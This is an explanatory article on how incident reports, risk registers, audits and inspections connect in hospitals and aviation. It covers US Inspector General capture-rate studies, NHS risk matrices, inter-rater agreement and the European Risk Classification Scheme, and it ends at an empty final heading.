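# How incident reports feed into risk assessment and audit in high-risk organisations

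## How incident reports, risk assessment and audit are meant to connect

Hospitals, airlines, nuclear power stations and other organisations whose failures can kill people ask their staff to report what went wrong and what nearly did. They also assess what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Their own auditors and outside inspectors check whether the precautions work. When a report shows that a precaution failed or only just held, the organisation should revise its risk assessment and change the precaution, and the auditors and inspectors should then check the change. In practice, different people often do each job, and any step can fail to lead to the next.

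Organised reporting of this kind began in aviation. In 1974 an airline crew in the United States misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too soon and hit a mountain. Investigators then learned that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines. According to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* (2004), the accident was part of the reason the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA agreed in 1976 to set up a voluntary, confidential reporting system, with limited immunity for those who used it. At the end of the 1970s the US nuclear regulator began using faults reported by plants to estimate how close each fault had brought a reactor to a serious accident. Hospitals followed from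 about 2000, after the reports *To Err Is Human* in the United States and *An Organization with a Memory* in Britain drew attention to the scale of medical harm. The US veterans' hospitals copied the aviation system directly, with NASA's help. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) found that the early optimism had given way to doubt that reporting alone reduces risk.

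### The basic terms

The examples in this table all concern one hazard, the transfusion of the wrong blood.

| Term | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event that caused harm, or a failure that could have | A patient receives blood meant for someone else |
| Near miss | An incident that could have caused harm but did not | A nurse connects the wrong bag and notices before the transfusion starts |
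| Incident log | The organisation's collected incident reports, usually a database | The software in which ward staff file their reports |
| Control | Anything that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe | Two nurses compare the bag with the patient's wristband |
| Risk assessment | A judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, given the controls in place | The transfusion team judges a fatal mismatch to be rare as long as both nurses do the check |
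| Risk register | The list of known risks, each with a rating, its controls and a responsible person | "Wrong blood transfused", with a high rating and the head of the blood bank as the responsible person |
| Corrective action programme | The system that records problems, ranks them, assigns fixes and checks that the fixes worked | A faulty wristband printer gets a priority, an engineer, a deadline and a later test |
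| Internal audit | A check of the organisation's own processes by staff who do not run them and who report to the board | Auditors look for the second nurse's signature in fifty transfusion records |
| Inspection | A check by an outside regulator with legal powers | Inspectors visit the ward, question staff and can order changes |

Official schemes define some of these words more narrowly. For WHO, a near miss is an incident that never reached the patient. If the patient receives the wrong bag but it happens to be compatible, WHO calls that a "no harm incident", while under the table's definition it is also a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* treats incidents and near misses as two separate kinds of "patient safety event". In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standard. Under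 its *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), an incident is an occurrence other than an accident, so a fatal crash does not count as one. Comparing incident totals between schemes therefore requires checking their definitions first.

"Corrective action programme" is a nuclear industry term. *Corrective Action Program*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) definition, covers judging each problem's importance to safety, setting priorities and tracking the problem until the plant has corrected it. Hospitals more often speak of action plans, which might not include such tracking.

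### One report, followed from the ward to the inspector

The following case and its numbers are invented. At two in the morning, a doctor on a children's ward prescribes 10 milligrams of morphine for a small child who should have 1 milligram. The prescribing software accepts the dose. The nurse who draws up the syringe thinks the volume looks wrong, recalculates the dose and rings the doctor, who corrects it. The child comes to no harm.

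When the nurse files a report, it should lead to an entry in the incident log that gives the drug, both doses, the time, the place, the controls that failed and the control that held. WHO cautions that a reporter's first account can be partial or mistaken, so the entry should keep it separate from anything an investigation adds later. The control that held, in this case one nurse's sense that a syringe looked too full, should have its own line. Many reporting forms include it, according to the textbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, because analysts can then strengthen safeguards that have already worked.

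A patient safety officer then scores the report. The score should determine how urgent the report is and whether anyone investigates it. If the hospital scores only the harm that occurred, this report gets the lowest score and probably goes no further. If it scores the harm that could have followed, the report scores near the top, because ten times the intended dose of morphine can stop a child's breathing.

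The officer next compares the scored report with earlier incidents in a log that staff can search. This should produce either a pattern or a reasoned finding that there is none. The search finds six earlier tenfold errors with opioids in children within a two-year period, four of them at night. The officer can find this pattern only because staff had filed all six errors in the same category. WHO lists classifications that do not allow this kind of grouping as a recurring weakness of hospital reporting.

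The pattern goes to the chief pharmacist, who is responsible for the entry "opioid overdose in a child" in the risk register. The entry is rated "rare" and names two controls: a pharmacist checks every prescription, and the nurse checks every dose. The investigation has found that no pharmacist works on the ward at night, so the chief pharmacist raises the rating and corrects the description of the first control. She could also have left the rating alone if she wrote down why, because this step should produce a decision that someone else can read.

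A revised entry should lead to a changed control, with a person responsible, a date and a test of whether it worked. The easiest change is an email reminding doctors to take care with decimal points. Drawing on the experience of other high-risk industries, WHO classes such alerts as weak measures, along with one-off training and new guidelines. A software limit that blocks any opioid dose too large for the child's weight would be stronger. But it could also delay pain relief for a dying child who needs an unusually high dose, so the hospital should consider that risk before introducing it. The US federal aviation rule *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (eCFR) requires airlines, charter operators and aircraft manufacturers to judge whether the risk would be acceptable with a new control before they introduce it.

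The board needs the changed rating, the cost of the software limit and a plain statement of what protects children during night shifts until the limit is ready, but not the nurse's report itself. It should then either provide money and set a deadline, or explicitly accept the risk for a stated period. Under the US aviation rule, each company must name the levels of management that can accept a safety risk, and one executive who controls both money and staff keeps final responsibility.

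Some months later, the internal auditors arrive with the board's decision, the register entry and the log. They type a tenfold dose into a test copy of the software to see whether it blocks the order. They also pick reports from the log and trace each one to the register, then pick register entries and look for the reports behind them. They give the board evidence about whether the limit and the hospital's process for using reports work. ICAO's safety management manual recommends documenting hazards, assessments and controls partly so that auditors can check whether the organisation has put its controls in place and whether they are effective.

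The inspectors start from the same papers, but they can also ask the nurse what happened after she filed her report. If nobody told her, the inspectors have learned something that isn't in the papers, and the hospital has given her a reason not to report next time. An inspection should end in findings that the regulator can enforce. Meanwhile, staff keep filing reports, and next year's will show whether tenfold doses still reach the nurses.

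### Linked and unlinked reports

A report is "linked" when a reader can trace it to a named risk, to the control that failed or held, and to a decision about them. In the invented case, a few cross-references are enough. The log entry includes the register entry's number, the missing pharmacist check and a reference to the chief pharmacist's decision, and the register entry lists the seven reports.

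Many organisations lack even this, although their incident log and risk register are both full. Different offices usually keep the two. Ward staff fill the log, which sorts events by type (falls, medication, equipment), and a local manager closes each report after noting an action. Senior managers fill the register, often in a yearly meeting and from their own judgement, and sort it by threat to the organisation, such as staff shortages or fraud. Each office can finish its work without reading the other's records, so a closed report is no evidence that anyone used it to update the register.

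The gap widens as the number of reports grows. WHO cites a large hospital in the English Midlands that receives 30,000 reports a year, and observes that effort in reporting systems tends to go into collecting, storing and analysing data, which leaves less for using it. In 2015 WHO and the European Union reviewed 407 incident reports in 25 formats from ten European countries. Countries widely used information from such reports to set national priorities, but the reviewers found the "learning" part of the systems of very limited use.

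In aviation, the separation between reporting and corrective action is partly deliberate. Connell explains that NASA's reporting system neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because pilots might stop trusting it if NASA took sides. Of the nine steps in a NASA risk assessment procedure, she finds the reports most useful in the second and third, where analysts identify threats and weak points. In later steps, analysts examine the controls, estimate probability and judge impact. Even a confidential system that works very well may therefore change no risk assessment unless an airline or regulator carries out the remaining steps.

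### Reacting to one event and revising the estimate of a risk

Organisations find it easier to react to an event than to reconsider a risk. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* includes a report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up because his new noise-cancelling headset had masked the warning horn. He recommended that pilots uncover one ear for landing. A pilot writing to the equivalent British system complained about that habit, because with aircraft noise in one ear and air traffic control in the other he often had to ask his fellow crew member to repeat things. Each remedy made sense for the event behind it, but neither pilot could judge how often headsets hide a warning, how often half-worn headsets cause a misunderstanding, or which of the two is more likely to end in an accident.

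In the hospital case, ringing the doctor and correcting the prescription was the reaction. Revising the estimate means changing the numbers in the risk assessment. Suppose the old assessment assumed one tenfold opioid error a year, a pharmacist who stops nine in ten of them, and a nurse who misses one in twenty of the rest. The expected rate of overdoses was then

1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years.

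The log, with the latest report, holds seven errors in two years. Five came at night, which makes 2.5 a year with no pharmacist to stop them. If the nurse still misses one in twenty, the night shifts alone give

2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 a year, or one in eight years.

The estimate has risen 25-fold although no child has been harmed. Most of the increase comes from the missing pharmacist check, which the hospital could have discovered by comparing a single report with the register.

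These calculations need accurate counts, but staff leave most incidents unreported, so seven is a minimum. As'ad, in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, points out that leaders who look only at totals cannot tell whether a rise means that safety is getting worse or that staff are reporting more. The calculation also assumes that near misses have the same causes as accidents, which researchers dispute. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites early data from the Dutch chemical industry that support the assumption, and Wright's analysis of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railway staff as evidence against it. Wright found that technical faults made up 21% of the causes in near misses but only 1% in unsafe acts such as breaches of braking procedure, where remote managerial causes dominated. These figures suggest that an organisation which collects only one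 kind of report will get a lopsided picture of its risks, but they do not show that near misses and accidents have different causes, because neither group contained accidents.

### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is the set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training that an organisation uses to manage safety. Organisations usually use it to assign the steps above to particular people. ICAO divides it into four parts.

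Safety policy sets out senior management's commitment to safety, who is accountable for it, how to report, and when people who report will not face discipline. Safety risk management covers finding hazards, assessing the risks and choosing controls. Safety assurance involves measuring safety performance, testing whether controls work and watching for changes that bring new risks. Safety promotion covers training and communication, including telling staff why a procedure has changed. The nurse in the invented case relies on safety policy when she reports a colleague's mistake without fear, and on safety promotion when somebody tells her what came of her report.

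Incident reports come in mainly through assurance, while risk assessments are part of risk management, so a report can lead to change only if its findings pass from one to the other. The US aviation rule in the eCFR requires a company to investigate incidents, run a confidential reporting system for employees and use the data to assess its controls. If the company finds a new hazard or an ineffective control, it must repeat the risk management process for it.

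Health care has adopted the framework more slowly. In 2023 HSSIB, England's health care safety investigator, examined how other industries use safety management systems and what hospitals could learn from them, and NHS England's *Safety management systems* still discusses their potential to improve patient safety. Adopting all four parts does not guarantee that an organisation will recognise a risk. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls over Washington for years before the 2025 midair collision there. The FAA's air traffic organisation had adopted all four parts by then but still failed to recognise the risk, as Price (2026) told the US accident investigation board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

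## Which events reach the incident log

An event gets into an incident log only if a member of staff notices it, thinks it worth reporting, has time to fill in the form and feels safe doing so. Events go unreported for each of these reasons, and some kinds far more often than others. In a hospital, a patient's fall is easy to notice and most nurses have been trained to report it, but a blood clot builds up over days and can look like part of the illness. The log therefore contains too few events, and in different proportions from those that occur on the wards.

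The capture rate is the share of incidents that are recorded in the log. A hospital can't calculate it from the log alone, because the log leaves out the unrecorded incidents. Someone has to find incidents by another route and check how many the hospital had recorded. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's watchdog, has done this twice with national samples of patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

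### How the Inspector General found the events

The events in the more recent exercise came from HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), which reviewed the medical records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses screened each record for "triggers", clinical clues to possible harm such as a note about a fall. Physicians then read the flagged records and those of every patient readmitted within 30 days, and decided whether care had caused harm, how serious the harm was and whether better care would have prevented it. They found 299 harm events, and a quarter of the patients had suffered at least one.

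The Inspector General's definition of harm includes any undesirable outcome of care, or of a failure to give care, that the underlying disease did not cause, even if nobody made a mistake. The physicians judged 43% of the events preventable. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that most of the rest were known side effects of proper treatment. Its example is a stroke patient who could not swallow, was correctly given a feeding tube, and then developed pneumonia after breathing in some of the feed.

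This objection matters for the capture rate because a hospital that wants only mistakes in its log will leave out that pneumonia on purpose, and the Inspector General will count it as a miss. But a hospital that never records such cases cannot find out whether one ward has three times as many as another. The Inspector General also cites the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's view that harm nobody can prevent today may become preventable with the next innovation.

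### Did hospitals improve between 2008 and 2018?

The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) sent each hospital a description of the events its patients had suffered and asked whether its systems had captured them. OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reported the first set of results, and its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) reported the second. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes the second set in more detail.

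| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in medical records | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Time between event and answer | About two years | More than four years |
| Captured | 14% (40 events) | 35% (94 events) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
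| Unclear | No such category | 16% |

The fall from 86% to 49% may overstate the improvement, because the two reports classified events differently. The 2012 report classified every event as either captured or not captured, while the 2025 report added a third group for the 16% of events where this was unclear. If hospitals captured none of these, they missed 65% of events.

The two reports also defined capture differently. The 2012 report counted entries in incident reporting systems, including specialist ones such as infection logs, and nurses had filed 31 of the 40 entries. The 2025 report also counted other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the gain may therefore come from hospitals looking for harm themselves, and staff may file no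 more reports than they did in 2008.

The longer delay before the second survey would have the opposite effect, making the later capture rate look lower than it was, because hospitals lose records and staff leave. In *Adverse Events*, an overview of all its work on the subject, HHS OIG says only that hospitals "may have improved". They probably did get better at knowing about harm, but the two studies cannot show by how much.

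### Why events went unrecorded

In the 2012 report, hospital administrators explained why each missing event had not been reported. For 62% of all events, they thought staff had not considered the event reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or the same thing happened often. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported, and the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. For 5% of events, symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

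The reasons in the 2025 report are similar, though the percentages now refer to missed events rather than all events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists them:

- staff did not consider the event to be harm (46%)
- staff could not easily tell it apart from the patient's disease (20%)
- recording it was not standard practice at the hospital (16%, although Fierce Healthcare gives 18%)
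- the hospital's systems should have captured it (8%)
- the harm appeared after discharge (4%).

Some hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

Neither study provides much evidence about fear, since hospitals supplied the reasons for not reporting and a manager may not know that a nurse kept quiet to avoid blame. ECRI's *Prevalence of Adverse Events* draws on studies of clinicians and lists fear of punishment, of lawsuits and of "telling on" a colleague among the barriers, along with lack of time and lack of feedback. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) separates fear from futility, the belief that reporting is safe but changes nothing, and suggests that the 2025 findings point more to futility. Legal protection for people who report may reduce fear, but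 it will not persuade a nurse who has never seen a report lead to anything, or one who doesn't think a catheter infection is reportable.

Incident logs miss serious events as well as trivial ones. In the 2008 sample, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. Four of the unreported deaths followed severe bleeding in patients on blood-thinning drugs. Ten years later, hospitals were still no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm.

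Whether staff reported an event depended much more on its type. They had reported every fall in the 2008 sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters. A hospital that ranked its risks by counting reports would have estimated its falls fairly well but underestimated catheter harm 17-fold. Some administrators told the Inspector General they worried that such uneven reporting can draw money towards harm that is easy to see. Outside hospitals, even falls can go unreported. In September 2025 the Inspector General found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital.

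Hospitals also seem to miss surgical harm often, and probably missed 73% of the surgical events in the 2022 review. Becker's Hospital Review states instead that events related to surgery and procedures made up 73% of missed events. That would be about 95 events, but the 2022 review classed only 22% of its 299 events, or about 66, as surgical or procedural.

### What happened to the events that hospitals captured

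The Inspector General had enough information about follow-up for only 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 (35%), and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement, such as staff training or closer monitoring. TechTarget divides the 17 by all 94 events, which gives 18%, but that is correct only if hospitals investigated none of the other 46. *Hospital 'harm events' slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds* (Early, 2025) wrongly reports that nearly half of hospitals failed to identify harm, when the Inspector General found that hospitals failed to identify nearly half of harm events.

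Hospitals gave much the same reasons for not investigating events as for not recording them: the harm was not preventable, it was an expected risk of treatment, or staff already knew the cause and had fixed it. In the 2012 report, hospitals had investigated 28 of the 40 captured events and changed a policy or practice after 5. The share investigated was twice as high as in 2025, but the numbers are small, and hospitals may have chosen more carefully which events to report. One obstacle in 2012 was that staff had filed 11 of the 40 reports in departmental systems, which the hospital's patient safety team could not see straight away.

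Hospitals should also have reported some captured events to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) compared the 94 events with the reporting rules of the states and of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The rules required hospitals to report 15 of the events (16%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 25%), and hospitals reported 5 of those. They reported 4 of the 9 infections that CMS required them to report but only 1 of the 8 events that states required; two events fell under both sets of rules. The seven events they did not report to states included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm. Hospitals also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 events.

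Confusion about the rules probably explains some of this. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the Inspector General's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The Inspector General also counted "don't know" as not reported, so the true number reported may be a little higher than 5. The 15 events are only those that hospitals had already captured, and a state cannot expect to hear about events that a hospital has no record of.

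### What the Inspector General recommended

Hospitals in Medicare have a legal duty to track harm, analyse its causes and act to prevent it. Inspectors, known in the US as surveyors, check whether they do. Most inspectors work for private accreditation bodies, which told the Inspector General in 2012 that they looked at how hospitals used information about events, but examined how hospitals collected it only if they saw signs of a problem. A hospital whose staff reported one harm event in seven could therefore pass inspection.

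The Inspector General asked CMS in 2012 to give accreditors guidance on this point, and in 2022 asked again for guidance to surveyors. CMS issued new guidance in 2023, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The 2025 recommendations went further. This was their status in September 2026, as given in HHS OIG's *Recommendations Tracker*:

| Recommendation | Agency | Status |
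|---|---|---|
| Agree on common definitions of harm and a way to classify it | CMS | Agreed, still open |
| The same | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Agreed, still open |
| Make sure surveyors prioritise the duty to track and prevent harm | CMS | Closed unimplemented on 19 November 2025 |
| Have Medicare's quality improvement contractors help hospitals find weak points in their reporting systems | CMS | Agreed, still open; next update due August 2027 |

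CMS at first neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation on surveyors, but the tracker now lists it as disagreeing. Surveyors still have the 2023 guidance, but no instruction to put this duty ahead of the many others they check. Common definitions would make hospitals' figures easier to compare, but would not by themselves give a hospital a reason to look for events its staff do not report.

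### How to read a rising count

The number of reports in a log depends on two things:

reports = events × capture rate

Suppose a hospital has 400 harm events a year. Its log would contain 56 of them at the 2012 capture rate of 14%, and 140 at the 2025 rate of 35%, though patients would be no less safe. If the capture rate had stayed at 14%, the same rise from 56 to 140 would mean that harm events had increased from 400 to 1,000. A reader can't tell from the log alone which of these happened.

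A fall in the number of incident reports doesn't necessarily mean that fewer incidents occurred. PSRP, Oregon's patient safety reporting programme, received fewer reports in 2017 than in any year since 2012 and warned readers not to conclude that care had become safer. A board that sets a target for fewer incident reports may reduce reporting without reducing incidents.

To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital needs a measure of harm that does not depend on staff deciding to report. Record review is the most thorough such measure. The 2022 report cites a study of 795 admissions at three hospitals that found 393 harm events, 354 of them with a trigger tool like the one the Inspector General's nurses used. Managed Care's *Are We Finally Getting Serious About Medical Errors?* describes research in which the tool found at least ten times as many confirmed serious events as the usual methods.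 If a hospital reviews a random sample of records every month with the same triggers, and harm stays level while reports rise, staff are probably reporting more. Matching the sampled events to the log also gives the capture rate, which analysts can use to correct a risk estimate for under-recording.

Record review takes a lot of staff time, and results from small samples vary widely by chance. If a quarter of patients suffer harm, a hospital that reviews 100 records a month should expect to count between about 17 and 33 harmed patients, so it may need many months to detect a real change. Reviewers also see only what somebody wrote down. The nurse who caught the tenfold morphine dose in the invented case might not have recorded it in the child's notes.

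Automated detection software can search every patient's electronic records for signs of harm, such as an emergency drug given to reverse an overdose or a blood test that suggests a new infection. It runs the same way however busy or frightened the staff are, so it is good for following trends. However, it finds only the kinds of harm that someone has written a rule for. Changing a rule can suddenly change the count, so hospitals should note the date of each change next to the figures.

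Staff surveys are weaker evidence of how much harm occurs, but they can reveal near misses that never appear in a patient's record. A hospital can ask staff whether they saw an incident in the past month, whether they reported it and, if not, why. If more of them say they reported what they saw and record review shows no change in harm, a rise in incident reports probably reflects better reporting. If their answers are the same as last year's but record review finds more harm, the hospital should treat the rise as real and look for the cause. Survey answers depend on memory and on whether staff believe the survey is anonymous, so staff who are afraid to report incidents may also understate them in the survey.

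## Scoring one report by the accident it could have become

Hospitals and aviation authorities use different methods to work out the score that helps decide whether anyone investigates a report.

### The hospital risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with the severity of an outcome along one side and its likelihood along the other. Hospital, mental health and ambulance trusts in the East of England used only these grids to evaluate risks, according to *Trust-level risk evaluation and risk control guidance in the NHS*.

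NPSA's *Model matrix* (2026), a template from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency, has five levels on each side. Consequence runs from 1 (negligible, an injury that needs little or no treatment) to 5 (catastrophic, such as a death). Likelihood runs from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). The user multiplies the two:

risk score = consequence × likelihood

Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. The hospital uses the grade to set priorities, choose which level of management handles the risk and decide whether to accept it.

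NPSA's instructions tell the user to score the potential outcomes of a risk, and to score the likelihood of those outcomes. Someone who scores the harm that actually occurred gets a very different answer. This is how the invented tenfold morphine error, which a nurse caught before it reached the child, could come out:

| Outcome scored | Consequence | Likelihood | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
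| What happened: no injury | 1 | 3, possible | 3 | Low |
| A child dies | 5 | 1, rare | 5 | Moderate |
| A child dies | 5 | 2, unlikely | 10 | High |
| A child dies | 5 | 3, possible | 15 | Extreme |

Scoring actual harm gives this lucky escape the same score as a grazed knee. Scoring the possible death avoids that, but the grade then depends on whether the user rates the likelihood as "rare", "unlikely" or "possible". NPSA prefers a predicted frequency where the user can give one, but the template describes each level only in words, and hospitals may adapt them. An estimate of one overdose in eight years could fit either "unlikely" or "possible".

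The choice of outcome affects the score even for everyday hazards. A scoring guide from Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust gives the example of a ward where patients fall daily. Most falls cause little or no injury, and that outcome scores 5 or 10. A fracture that needs surgery is a major consequence but rare or unlikely, so it scores 4 or 8. A manager could defend any of the four scores, and minor injuries can score higher than fractures.

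Multiplication causes a further problem, because a rare death and an almost certain trivial injury both score 5. English hospitals use many different matrices, and *A Review of Risk Matrices Used in Acute Hospitals in England* found that the design of some might make staff more likely to rank risks in the wrong order.

Some health services score potential harm separately from actual harm. The *Swedish national survey on MR safety compared with CT* scored each incident for the worst outcome that a similar incident could have, and also scored actual injuries. Keeping both scores prevents people from overlooking a dangerous event because it ended well.

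### How handlers rated 1,225 Finnish reports

Tuppurainen, Turunen and Haatainen (2026), in *Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports*, analysed 1,225 reports that health centres, home care services and other organisations sent to a Finnish university hospital between 2015 and 2021. Most concerned information that was missing or wrong when a patient moved between organisations. Working alone, the line manager of the unit that received a report combined the consequences of the event with the estimated probability that it would happen again, then rated it in one of five categories, from insignificant to serious.

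Managers rated 15% of the reports insignificant, 52% low and none serious. They left 8% without a category, so about a quarter were moderate or significant. The harm to the patient was unknown or unrecorded in 32% of the reports, so at least 24% had a risk rating even though the harm was not known.

These figures don't prove that managers rated the reports too low. Finnish law requires staff to report severe incidents directly to the person in charge, and Tuppurainen and colleagues suggest that such incidents may never enter the voluntary system. But 38% of the reports were near misses, and a manager who takes "consequences" to mean the harm that occurred would start all of them at the bottom of the scale.

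The managers also had to imagine an "average" patient in an "average" situation. This stops them from giving an incident a lower rating because the patient happened to be robust, but it also leaves out the frail patient whom the same mistake would kill. Tuppurainen and colleagues recommend that independent, trained assessors do the rating instead.

### How far scorers agree

In another Finnish study, *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026), a panel of seven experts re-rated the harm from 47 errors that head nurses in intensive care units had originally rated. The panel gave the same rating as the head nurses for 25 of the errors (53%).

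Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors who reviewed the same records agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. They reported harm so rarely that random guesses made at the same rates would have agreed about 92% of the time.

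For the potassium errors, kappa was 0.34. Kurttila and colleagues write that the panel rated most errors as more severe than the head nurses had, but their table shows a higher rating for 13 errors and a lower one for 6. The head nurses had rated the other 3 "not known". In one case, staff had given potassium through a peripheral line, normally a drip in the hand or arm, at 20 times the concentration above which it can cause serious harm. The head nurse rated the harm minor and the panel rated it serious. The panel included several professions and had no stake in the ward, but it worked from short descriptions years later, so its ratings aren't necessarily the correct ones.

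In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals rated nine written scenarios, and their agreement was lower still, with a kappa of 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose "moderate harm" and 103 chose "sentinel event", which on this scale means the error may have contributed to a death. A wrong label does no harm until someone acts on the wrong result, so the nurses probably differed in how much of the possible later harm they counted.

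Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training, but the usual kind does not seem to be enough, since almost all the nurses had attended patient safety training and 63% had been taught the grading criteria. Two earlier studies found kappas of 0.45 and 0.48. In one of them the raters were quality, risk and safety managers, who do this work more often.

Scorers can also agree closely while using a poor rule. The two researchers who coded complaints for *Getting the whole story* reached 0.63 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings, but they counted near misses as "no harm". Two people who follow that rule perfectly will both put the morphine error at the bottom of the list. Scoring potential harm requires more imagination than scoring actual harm, so scorers may well agree less. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, asked people to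 rate the hazards of public leisure activities and found that ratings still varied widely after long reflection.

### The European scheme for aviation

European law requires aviation authorities to score an incident by the accident it could have become. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the method, the European Risk Classification Scheme. The analyst judges what the worst likely accident would have been and how close the incident came to it, regardless of the actual outcome.

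The analyst begins by choosing the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, such as a collision in the air, a collision on a runway or a fire. The size of the aircraft and any populated area nearby then determine how many people could have died. Together these give a severity letter. For most types of accident, the letters mean:

- X: more than 100 possible deaths
- S: 20 to 100
- M: 2 to 19
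- I: one
- E: injuries only.

There is also an A, for incidents that could not have led to an accident.

A number from 0 to 9 then shows how close the accident was. It comes from a list of eight "barriers", the scheme's word for controls, each with a fixed weight:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
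| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| 4. Situational awareness: people notice the danger and act | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery from a situation that is about to become an accident | 1 |
| 7. Protections that limit the outcome, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy, which applies only to excursions (such as leaving the runway), ground damage and other injuries | 1 |

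The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the incident, then adds its weight to the weights of the later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers don't count, because the incident had already got past them. The barrier score is half the total, rounded up. A score of 0 means that no barriers were left and the accident happened.

The letter and number together determine a colour. Red means high risk, yellow elevated and green low. They also determine a numerical value, which analysts can use to combine many incidents:

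value = severity factor × 10^(6 − barrier score)

The severity factor is 1 for X, 0.5 for S, 0.1 for M, 0.01 for I and 0.001 for E.

Pelchen-Medwed (2023), of the EU aviation safety agency, explains in *European Risk Classification Sheme* that only the authorities have to use the scheme. Since January 2023, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required them to review and endorse the rating in every report, and to convert ratings that airlines or air traffic services made by other methods. A Finnish line manager's rating gets no such review. The scheme was not in use over Washington before the 2025 midair collision.

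### A near-collision scored four ways

Suppose that an airliner with 70 seats and a two-seat training aircraft are on course to collide. Fewer than 100 people could die, so the severity is S. (With a second 70-seat airliner in place of the trainer it would be X.) Nobody is hurt in any of these versions:

| What prevented the collision | What remained | Sum of weights | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
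| The airliner's pilots noticed the trainer early and turned | Warning system, late recovery, protections | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | S4, yellow | 50 |
| The same, but the warning system would not have worked | Late recovery, protections | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | S2, red | 5,000 |
| The captain swerved at the last second | Protections | 1 + 1 = 2 | S1, red | 50,000 |
| Luck: nobody saw anything, and the aircraft just missed | Nothing | 1 | S1, red | 50,000 |

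A scorer who looked only at actual harm would rate all four alike, but the European scheme scores a last-second swerve 1,000 times higher than an early turn. This helps identify reports worth investigating, and Pelchen-Medwed suggests starting with the red scores and those at the upper end of yellow.

The table also shows a weakness in the scheme, which counts a barrier recorded as "remaining assumed" just as much as one recorded as "remaining known". The pilots turned before any warning sounded, so nobody knows whether one would have. The trainer's transponder, the radio device that collision warnings rely on, may have been switched off. If the analyst checks and finds that it was, the value rises by a factor of 100 and the colour changes from yellow to red. Authorities should therefore note which barriers an analyst only assumed, and check them first when an assumption decides the colour.

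The weights are fixed, so a warning system counts for 3 whether or not the crew has practised responding to it. Since two points change the value tenfold, three points imply that a working warning system makes an accident roughly 30 times less likely. The regulation does not give the evidence for this or any other weight. Adding weights on this scale is equivalent to multiplying the barriers' chances of failure, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. They may not, since a tired crew could miss the other aircraft and then respond late to the warning.

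Rounding also hides some differences. The captain's swerve and pure luck both score S1, although only the swerve is something an airline can train pilots to do.

### Adding up the scores

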